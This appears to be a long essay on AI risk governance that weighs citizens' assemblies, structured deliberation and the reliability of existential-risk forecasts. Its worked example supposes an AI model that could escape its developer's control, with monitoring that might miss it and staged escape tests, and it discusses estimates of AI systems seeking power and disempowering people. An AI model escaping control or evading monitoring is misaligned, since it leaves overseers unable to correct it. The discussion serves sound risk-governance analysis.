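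An August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, suggests a similar division of labour. Assemblies would decide how much risk society should bear, agree in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent and may involve information that is dangerous to share. This seems sensible, although the two roles are not fully separate. Someone has to decide what counts as an emergency, and it should not be a government that wants the extra powers.

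Landemore's other plans give more detail about who might convene a global assembly and what force its conclusions would have. In a 2023 Fortune article, Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed that the United Nations commission a worldwide deliberation. Separate groups, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy, would design and run it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it, with a balance between richer and poorer parts of the world.

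*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which Landemore published a month before the essay with Tang, again names the United Nations as the natural convener of a global assembly. The assembly would follow quicker online consultations and produce a constitution for AI. No court could enforce it, and Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite and can't ignore without harming their reputations. Countries and companies that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals for chips and computing power.

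These sanctions would work best on the countries that matter least to the AI race. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so other countries can hardly threaten to cut the United States off from them. Reputational pressure would also work slowly. Landemore expects the constitution to gain authority over decades and admits that many countries violate the human-rights declaration every day. A developer that must decide this year whether to trust its rivals needs assurance much sooner. An assembly that the United Nations convenes would also owe its existence to governments, including the two whose race it is supposed to witness.

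### The company board and the UN

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier proposed that a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world replace OpenAI's appointed directors or sit alongside them, according to an article from Democracy Without Borders. OpenAI was unusual in that a board with a duty to humanity was meant to control the business.

This would give citizens legal power over one company's releases, which the global assembly would lack. But it would give them no power over the company's rivals, and legal power can fail under pressure. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Citizens chosen by lot would have had the same trouble enforcing the dismissal.

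The Citizens' Track on AI has a more modest aim. It wants local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into international talks, especially the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign has about 30 supporting organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups from India and Uganda. It launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of its events in Geneva, and published practical recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of the month. In September it began designing a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. A place in the Dialogue would let citizens influence what diplomats discuss, but would give them no say over whether a company trains a particular model.

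### Fairer, wiser or more durable?

Advocates of assemblies often conflate the claims that participation is fairer, that it produces better judgments and that it makes decisions last. A decision can have some of these qualities without the others. A fair vote can produce a foolish policy, and a central bank can make wise and lasting decisions with hardly any public involvement.

The fairness claim is the easiest to defend. People who may die in a catastrophe should have some say in whether others run the risk, even if they would decide no better than a company would. Austin argues that the financial and political incentives of the people now in charge all favour acceleration, and asks that any new system be representative, transparent and accountable. An assembly chosen by lot is representative but not very accountable, because voters can't remove its members, while Congress is more accountable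 but less representative. An assembly that is fair to humanity may also seem unfair to a particular country. If 1,000 people were chosen worldwide in proportion to population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese, and many American voters would reject the assembly's authority over American companies.

Cremer and Kemp base the claim about better judgment partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled people searching for the best solution to a problem. Each searcher has a few methods for improving an answer and stops when none of them helps. The most able searchers tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck on the same answer, while a more varied group is more likely to include someone who can improve it. Landemore extends this to argue that large, inclusive groups will usually decide better than a few wise people.

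The model assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer when they see it. That is often true of engineering problems, but two experts on AI catastrophe may disagree about which of two estimates is better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has also argued that the theorem is trivial and tells us little about real groups. Members of an assembly hear the same witnesses, so their mistakes may not cancel out.

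Landemore has some practical evidence that public input can improve an AI system. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that a model should follow, then trained a model on them. In some areas it gave less biased answers than a model trained on principles Anthropic had written. This is encouraging but not surprising, because ordinary people know a good deal about unfair treatment. It is little evidence of whether they could spot a flawed safety test.

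Cremer and Kemp's narrower claim, that the public would veto monstrous plans, is easier to believe. They doubt that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a technological paradise. They add that democracies avoid famines and that surveys show little support for using nuclear weapons. But in a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. Citizens may reject plans that would sacrifice themselves but accept ones that would sacrifice foreigners, which is an argument for a global assembly on AI.

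Landemore and Tang's proposal depends most on the hope that participation makes decisions hold, which is also the hope with the least support. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that real democracy is a struggle between people over power and resources, and that it has little to do with public input schemes that stay non-binding until a company decides otherwise. A related essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI and Democratic Publics*, recommends paying less attention to temporary assemblies and more to enduring publics that shape how people behave together. A trade union can strike and a party can vote a government out, but the members of an assembly go home after the final session. Unless a lasting organisation takes up their recommendations, a government or a company can ignore them with few consequences.

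## Combining analysis with deliberation

Some writers on risk give modellers and the public different jobs and expect each to correct the other, because a risk model can leave out what the public cares about most and an assembly can vote for a policy that wouldn't work. They usually start from *Understanding Risk* (1996). A committee of the US National Research Council wrote it for federal agencies, whose risk studies kept failing to settle disputes over toxic chemicals and nuclear waste.

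The committee examined risk characterisation, the step at which an agency turns technical findings into something officials and the public can use. In 1983 the Council had described this step as a summary at the end of the analysis, requiring very little judgement. The 1996 committee rejected that view in the opening chapter of its report, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*. It wanted agencies to start from the decision they had to make and let that decision determine what the analysts studied.

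Dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, was one of the committee's examples. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent $6 million reassessing the danger and wrote a 96-page summary of research that had cost about $1 billion. Scientists still disagreed about how strongly dioxin causes cancer. The committee doubted that an agreed answer would have been much use to a town deciding whether to accept a waste incinerator, because incinerators emit many other chemicals and residents might care more about whether their town already had more than its share of toxic sites. It argued that an agency's science has to be accurate and also address the questions that matter to the decision.

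In another example, a company in East Liverpool, Ohio, built a hazardous-waste incinerator and then ran test burns to see how risky it was. Some neighbours distrusted the whole assessment because they feared that by the time the results came in, too much money would have gone into the plant for the government to refuse it. An AI company that tests for dangerous capabilities only after paying to train a model gives outsiders the same reason for distrust.

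### Before, during and after the analysis

Discussion has to start before the experts' analysis, because somebody must define the problem and decide who takes part. It continues during the analysis, when people choose assumptions to fill gaps in the data. Afterwards, they judge how far to rely on the results and may send the analysts back with new questions. People often assume that experts should finish their analysis before anyone else discusses it, but *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* calls this a misunderstanding.

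An EPA negotiation over drinking water shows how analysis and deliberation can work together. Chlorine kills germs in water but also forms by-products that can cause cancer. The EPA saw a trade-off between the two risks and planned to cap the by-products. Some of the negotiators asked whether water companies could instead remove the natural organic matter that reacts with the chlorine. They heard from 23 specialists, and new data suggested that cleaner reservoirs would help but would not be enough. The negotiators never agreed on a single definition of the problem, but they did agree on what a good solution had to achieve, including affordability and the protection of vulnerable groups. They ended up proposing both a cap and a prevention rule, which nobody had expected at the start.

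Outsiders also changed the result when the Florida Power Corporation was choosing a site for a coal-fired power station from 172 possible areas. An advisory group of community leaders wanted the plant built near land that people had already disturbed, to spare untouched areas. This criterion was missing from the experts' list, and it strongly influenced the final choice. The example is more persuasive than a general appeal to diverse perspectives because it shows what the experts missed and what difference it made.

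In *Principles for Risk Characterization*, the committee accepted standard procedures instead of a full process for routine permits, as long as the affected parties had helped design the procedures and could review them from time to time. For AI, this might mean a standard set of tests for minor updates and a full process for a model with a new and dangerous capability. The committee also wanted agencies to protect analysts from political pressure.

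### How often does participation help?

The Council reviewed the evidence twelve years later in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). It concluded that participation usually improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and people's capacity to take part in later ones, but it also found cases in which participation made matters worse.

The largest source discussed in *The Effects of Public Participation* is a study of 239 environmental cases by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford. Fewer than a quarter of the processes built around public meetings and hearings were highly successful, compared with more than 90% of negotiations and mediations. But Beierle and Cayford warned that groups in the more intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving out people or issues.

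Among the 239 cases, those that scored well on the quality of the decision also tended to score well on trust and on resolving conflict. This offers some reassurance about a worry among government scientists that participation would make decisions more popular but less sound. According to Beierle, the EPA's science advisers asked the agency in 1999 whether its work with stakeholders was moving it away from good science.

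Much of the other evidence is participants' own opinions, which may be generous after months of work. On 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science, participants in eight EPA rules negotiated with interested parties gave better ratings than participants in six conventional rules. Yet the negotiated rules led to just as many lawsuits. Stakeholders in 20 estuaries with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and agreement than those in 10 estuaries without one, but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation.

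In one of the few true experiments, Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. Those who were told that the public had helped plan the mission were more likely to support the decision, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. So public participation can make a decision more acceptable even to people who took no part in it. But a company might win the same support with a consultation that changed nothing.

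The reviewers acknowledged such abuses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes their finding that participation has sometimes "done more harm than good" and their demand that agencies commit to using what they learn. In *Practice*, the reviewers found that success was more likely when all affected parties helped to define the problem and design the process, and when everyone could see how the process worked. No single format was best, and the evidence on broad participation was mixed. Among studies of the US Forest Service, ten identified it as a key to success and six suggested the opposite.

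The reviewers acknowledged that researchers who study participation may favour it, and that controlled comparisons are rare. The evidence also comes from environmental decisions, many of them about a particular river, forest or waste site. Renn and Schweizer (2008) note in *Inclusive Risk Governance* that trust grows most easily at the local level, where people know one another, and is much harder to build on complex subjects such as biodiversity. AI catastrophe is even more remote from local experience. The review gives good reason to expect participation to improve the questions AI modellers ask, but little reason to expect it to improve estimates of whether a model would try to escape.

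### Stakeholders, experts and citizens

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, turned the general idea into a procedure called cooperative discourse. It has three steps, each led by a different group:

1. Organised interests, such as companies and campaign groups, list everything they think matters. The organisers arrange the list as a value tree, which runs from broad aims such as health down to criteria that someone can measure.
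2. Experts who disagree with one another estimate how each option would perform on each criterion. They meet, compare their estimates and revise them, and they record any disagreements that remain.
3. Citizens chosen at random hear from the experts and the interest groups, weigh the criteria, and recommend an option.

The separation of roles is sensible. Campaign groups can insist that experts study a harm but can't choose the estimate, and experts can't decide that jobs matter more than clean air.

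*Implementing Structured Participation for Regional Level Waste Management Planning* (Schneider, Oppermann and Renn, 1998) describes a large trial in the Northern Black Forest in Germany, where three counties and the city of Pforzheim needed new waste-treatment plants. Interest groups first forecast the amount of waste and discussed the technology, and politicians then settled on one incinerator and two biomechanical plants. Sixteen communities were possible sites. About 200 of their residents, chosen at random, formed ten panels, each with the same number of people from every community.

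Every panel ranked the sites unanimously. This is impressive because any ranking meant accepting that a plant might be built near someone in the room. The panels built their own value trees, weighted the criteria and discussed compensation for the chosen communities. Each then sent three delegates to a final conference, which combined the ten rankings into one recommendation.

The trial also had serious weaknesses. When Schneider and colleagues wrote, the local parliaments had not yet made the final decision, so nobody knew whether the recommendation would affect it. The delegates needed more time. The process was too expensive to become standard, and a research centre had to pay part of the cost. The organisers also ran out of time for the structured meeting of experts in the second step, and used site visits, presentations and interviews instead. A waste plant is a familiar technology,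 so the citizens could probably manage without that meeting. But this means the trial did not test the step that would be most important for AI, where experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Mapping the disagreement

Cooperative discourse is meant to produce a recommendation. Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, designed multi-criteria mapping to show why people disagree, whether or not they can reach agreement. Each participant chooses criteria, gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each, and weights the criteria. The researcher then calculates a range of overall scores for each option.

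Suppose a security researcher and a hospital manager compare a full release of an AI model with a release to a few vetted customers. They score both options out of 100 for containment and benefits, and happen to agree on the scores. The full release gets 10 to 60 for containment and 90 to 100 for benefits. The limited release gets 50 to 80 for containment and 60 to 80 for benefits.

| | Full release | Limited release |
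|---|---|---|
| Security researcher (70% containment, 30% benefits) | 34 to 72 | 53 to 80 |
| Hospital manager (30% containment, 70% benefits) | 66 to 88 | 57 to 80 |

The researcher prefers the limited release and the manager prefers the full one. Their scores are identical, so they disagree only because of their weights, and more testing would resolve the disagreement only if it changed the scores a great deal. If they had used the same weights but different scores, more testing would be the obvious next step. The ranges also overlap, so neither should be very confident in their preference.

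Stirling and Sue Mayer tried the method on genetically modified oilseed rape in Britain in the late 1990s. Twelve specialists with opposing views compared growing the crop under various controls with organic and other kinds of farming. They considered economic, social and ethical effects as well as health and the environment. Stirling and Mayer did not merge the twelve results into a single ranking, because an average would have hidden the disagreements they were trying to show. Separate results are useful to a regulator who wants to understand a dispute, but the regulator still has to choose between the options.

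### Policies that do tolerably well

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for choosing a policy when people can't agree on a model. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making, one of the best-known of these methods. Analysts test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, then redesign it and test it again. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well in most combinations, even if it is the best in none.

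Analysts often compare policies by their regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available on the same assumptions. This example adds a third expert and a third option to the release decision described at the start. The new, race-focused expert thinks that waiting would let a careless rival take the lead, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3% if the company releases now and 0.9% if it waits. The new option is a six-month release to vetted customers, worth 95 units if nothing goes wrong. The worried expert puts its chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, the sceptic at 0.002% and the race-focused expert at 0.4%. A catastrophe still counts as a loss of 20,000 units.

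| Expected value according to | Release now | Wait six months | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | −101 | 70 | 55 |
| Sceptic | 98 | 90 | 95 |
| Race-focused expert | 40 | −91 | 15 |
| **Largest regret** | **171** | **131** | **25** |

The limited release is nobody's first choice, but it is never more than 25 units worse than the best option. The company can choose it without deciding which expert is right. A modeller who gave the three experts equal credence would also choose the limited release, which averages 55. A longtermist might reply that the regret calculation is therefore really expected-value reasoning, but it doesn't require the company to decide how much credence each expert deserves.

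Comparing options by their largest regret still requires choosing the experts. Without the race-focused expert, the largest regret from waiting falls to 8, compared with 15 for the limited release, so waiting becomes the robust choice. A fourth expert with a more extreme view could change the answer again.

Another way to handle deep uncertainty is to make plans that can change as evidence comes in. London's long-term flood plan, for example, links later defences to measurements of sea level, so that engineers can build sooner if it rises faster than expected. An AI regulator could widen a limited release in stages and agree beforehand which warning signs would halt it. This approach works well for floods because the sea rises slowly, but it would work badly for an AI system that gave no warning before a catastrophe.

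The Odyssean Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks, proposes combining these methods with citizens' assemblies. Experts would look for emerging dangers, modellers would explore how different policies perform across many futures, and an assembly would weigh the trade-offs. The methods fit together well because an assembly of lay people can discuss whether to give up some of the benefits in most futures to avoid ruin in a few, even though it can't tell which expert's probability is correct.

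### A design for a release threshold

Suppose a regulator must decide when a company may release an AI model that can copy itself out of the company's computers. A combined process might run as follows.

| Stage | Who does the work | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Company staff, independent safety researchers, customers, unions and opponents of the release | The question, the options and a list of harms |
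| First modelling | Two teams, at least one of which the company does not choose | A range for each option, and a list of what the models omit |
| First hearing | 100 citizens chosen by lot | Questions, extra options and requests for tests |
| Second modelling | The same teams, with outside testers | Test results and revised ranges |
| Recommendation | The citizens | A rule for release, with reasons |
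| Decision | The regulator, by a fixed date | A decision, with published reasons for any departure from the rule |

The company might begin by asking whether the model is safe enough to release in January. The framing group could instead ask under what conditions, if any, a company may release such a model. The answer could then be a limited release or no release at all.

At the first hearing, the assembly sees the experts' probabilities for each step side by side, along with who employs each expert. It doesn't need details that would help an attacker. The worried expert gives a 20% chance to each of two steps, that the AI would try to escape and that the company's monitoring would miss it, while the sceptic gives each 2%. A member asks both experts what evidence would change their minds about the monitoring.

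That question goes back to the modellers, who ask outside testers to stage 100 escapes. If the worried expert is right, the monitoring should miss about 20. If the sceptic is right, it should miss about two. Suppose it misses three, and both experts adopt 3%. The worried expert's total falls from 1% to 0.15%, and the sceptic's rises from 0.01% to 0.015%. They now differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. (The result may still be too optimistic, because a real escape might be cleverer than a staged one.)

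The break-even chance of about 1 in 1,800 still lies between the experts' estimates, which are now about 1 in 670 and 1 in 6,700. More staged escapes won't settle the decision, because they can't show whether the AI would choose to escape on its own. But the citizens' values could settle it. If they judge a catastrophe to be ten times worse, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 18,000, and both experts would wait.

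This wouldn't persuade the race-focused expert. If waiting makes a catastrophe more likely, a stronger wish to avoid one is a reason to release sooner. The citizens' values can settle the matter only when the experts agree about which option is safer.

Emergencies need a different arrangement, because nobody can convene 100 people while a copy of the model is spreading. Under the division of tasks in *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, experts would diagnose the incident, and the assembly would deliberate before and after it. In this case, the assembly could agree in advance that the regulator may shut the model down for 14 days but may not search private messages without a court order. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the regulator kept to those limits.

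This division is clear and practical for incidents but less helpful for forecasts, because estimating the chance of a catastrophe before a release is neither a statement of values nor a diagnosis of something that has happened. Most of the dispute between modellers and advocates of participation is about such estimates. For these, the 1996 committee's back-and-forth between analysts and the public is more useful than a strict division.

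### Who frames the question, and who has the last word?

A strict division also fails because experts make value judgements while they work. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) argues that the values used in technical analyses for public policy should reflect the public's own. In the staged escapes, for instance, testers have to decide whether an alarm that sounds after an hour counts as a success, so two testers could report different miss rates from the same logs.

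Switzerland has gone further than most countries in involving lay people in this kind of work. When it searched for a place to bury nuclear waste, a region near Zurich set up a lay Safety Panel, which took part in the technical evaluation of safety on the region's behalf (Emmenegger, 2026). A similar panel for AI could question the testers' definitions before the tests begin.

Someone still has to choose the panel, the experts and the options. The 2008 reviewers called "the power to define the questions to be addressed" critical, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. In the regret table, whoever decides whether to invite the race-focused expert also decides whether the company should wait. The 1996 committee proposed letting the affected parties discuss who should take part, and requiring anyone who wants to exclude people to justify it. This is a good rule, but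 someone has to convene the first discussion.

People can also refuse to join. Renn and Schweizer point out that some groups may withdraw because they reject how the organisers have framed an issue, and that others may benefit if the process collapses. A campaigner who wants to ban self-copying AI might feel that agreeing to discuss release thresholds already means losing. A company that wants no threshold might be happy for the talks to drag on.

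The synthesis is weakest when the analysts and the citizens still disagree when a decision is due. The 1996 committee said the organisation running the process should decide when to stop, and suggested that participants agree beforehand on a rule such as a majority vote, or a veto for any two members acting together. Such rules can end a discussion, but they don't bind whoever makes the final decision. In California, a project to rank environmental risks took up residents' concerns about fairness, and the governor then distanced himself from its findings.

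One reasonable rule would let the regulator overrule an assembly for rejecting a well-tested fact, such as the number of staged escapes the monitoring missed, but not for setting a stricter limit on risk. The rule doesn't cover the chance that an AI would try to escape, because no test has settled it and it isn't a matter of values. If the assembly believes the worried expert and the regulator believes the sceptic, everyone can see exactly where they disagree, but the regulator still decides, or the company does if it convened the process itself.

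## Are estimates of AI catastrophe reliable enough to guide decisions?

Every estimate of AI catastrophe depends partly on guesses that no test has settled, such as how likely an AI system is to try to escape its developer's control. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They object when a government restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, because of an estimate that nobody can justify to the people affected. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and companies' use of forecasts for their own decisions.

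### No reference class, no theory, no track record

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to base a probability on, such as the accident records of drivers of the same age in the same city. People have suggested several for AI catastrophe, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

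A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. Physicists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have tried to predict the computing power that human-level AI would need by estimating how many computations a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and they point out that knowing the computing power needed wouldn't settle whether people could control such an AI.

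A forecaster's good track record may not make up for having no past cases or theory from which to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting the arrival of aliens, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe is almost as unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring hardly penalises a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 points to the penalty and a forecast of 1 in a million adds practically nothing, a difference too small to notice among the scores for everyday questions. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly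 between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident which was better using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, another common measure.

Those huge numbers come from mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones. A test of only rare events would expose exaggeration much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and 1% is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens, so seeing none would be evidence that the forecasts were too high. Their other point is harder to answer, because a forecaster who proved reliable about rare floods or bank failures would still have to show that the skill carried over to AI.

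### What defenders of forecasting reply

Forecasters who defend these estimates answer that policymakers can't avoid judging the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they write that restricting AI development would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event with no reference class, as a reader pointed out in a comment below their essay. If nobody knows how large the risk is, governments should also want policies that help when the risk is high.

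Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom carries the burden of proof. This principle is familiar in liberal politics, but it doesn't clearly favour AI developers, who may be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it.

Stating beliefs as numbers can also reveal contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" might hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. If the sceptic also gives such an attack a 1% chance, the figures are inconsistent, because the scenarios with an attack alone contribute a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate.

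Another defence is that a crowd's forecast can show how a danger is changing. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance. By 11 February they gave it 70%, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is good evidence for forecasts of war but weaker evidence for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there have been many past invasions to learn from and no AI catastrophes.

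Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that probabilities are a good way to communicate. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower. But the example seems to support stating probabilities, because without the 15% listeners would have heard only that Khan was an optimist.

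### A tournament about extinction

The most thorough attempt to estimate these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams, explained their reasoning in writing, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-run questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

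One question asked for the chance that by 2100 AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's mind much. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they had been looking for support for what they already believed, on questions so distant that they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

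The tournament also had more ordinary faults. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Roughly half the experts dropped out. Some participants complained of careless answers and thin discussion, and one thought most of the useful persuasion happened in the first couple of weeks. Better-run debates might have narrowed the gap more.

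In 2023 the institute tried a smaller version, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Much of their disagreement came from general views about how the world works. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, even some sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, so the two groups disagreed partly about when it might happen.

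### AI progress was faster than most people forecast

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. In July of that year, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These results cast doubt, at least on AI, on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice that anyone who trusted either group should trust the superforecasters.

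The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their level of concern about existential risk. The sample of questions was small and only some were about AI, so the analysis may have missed a weak link. But nobody can yet use the tournament's track records to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

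Later forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. But AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. By his count, superforecasters and the general public did worst, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

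Todd's is one writer's selection, and other checks found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and later revised the figure to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and national income by now.

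### What this implies about catastrophe

Forecasters who misjudged the speed of AI progress have some reason to change their estimates of catastrophe. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Their answers help to show how much the estimates of catastrophe should change.

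| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | From AI, with no assumption about AGI | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The first column differs from the earlier results because fewer people answered this survey. The superforecasters had given AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. If they became sure that AGI would arrive by then, their estimate of extinction would more than quadruple. But the experts' estimate would rise too, so the gap between the groups would shrink only from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do once it existed, which no benchmark has tested.

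The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) suggests that the disagreement about timing has since faded. The institute surveyed a newer panel in April and May 2026 and defined AGI as AI that can beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact since 2025, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by more.

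The update gives no probability of catastrophe. A majority of both groups expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, so people who expect powerful AI don't necessarily expect disaster. (They may also think a good outcome likely and still see a 5% chance of a terrible one.)

Carlsmith's model, which multiplies six conditional probabilities, gives a similar result. He gave a 65% chance that developers would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070. Raising that to 99% to reflect AI's rapid progress increases his overall estimate only from 5.1% to 7.8%. Faster progress might also leave less time for safety work and so raise the later probabilities, but someone would have to judge by how much.

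### Moving every factor by twenty points

The later probabilities in Carlsmith's model are the most uncertain. The next table shows the effect of moving each factor by twenty percentage points, with factors capped at 99%.

| Condition | Twenty points lower | Carlsmith's figure | Twenty points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to | 60% | 80% | 99% |
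| Safe versions are much harder to build | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| They disempower nearly everyone | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **5.1%** | **25%** |

The highest product is about 70 times the lowest. A mistake about one factor changes the total much less. Replacing one of the two 40% figures with 20% lowers the total to 2.6%, and replacing it with 60% raises the total to 7.7%.

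All six figures may be wrong in the same direction, because one person chose them all and a generally gloomy or cheerful view of AI would probably affect every one. If the errors were unrelated and each figure were equally likely to be too high or too low, this would happen only once in 32 times. Averaging several people's answers helps only if they don't share the same outlook.

### The same survey can give 18.7% or 1.6%

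The method of averaging can change the answer as much as the inputs do. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people, mostly from communities interested in AI risk, to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's model. The steps lead to an out-of-control AI causing a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average estimates for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

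Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. For each step, a simulation drew one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplied the answers together. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers at other steps can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised the results with their geometric mean, which was about 1.6%.

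Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.1%, depending on facts about AI that nobody knows yet. The ordinary average is about 15%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two risks multiplied together, is 1.7%. Someone who has to act before finding out faces a 15% chance of catastrophe, so an expected-value calculation should use the ordinary average. In Bates's simulations that average must stay close to 18.7%, because the average of the products of independent draws equals the product of their averages. The simulations therefore didn't show that the risk was lower than the respondents had thought.

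The estimates show how much the risk might vary between plausible cases. If half of those cases are nearly safe and a few are terrible, research that reveals which case we are in could be very valuable. Bates found that one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI before it gained too much power. Respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that people couldn't contain it in time, compared with 57% among all respondents.

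Random mixing has a drawback too, because it combines one person's optimism about containment with another's pessimism about safe design and may produce a set of beliefs that nobody holds. Bates himself doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible, and compares it to a bone-marrow donor facing a 1.6% chance of dying to save a stranger.

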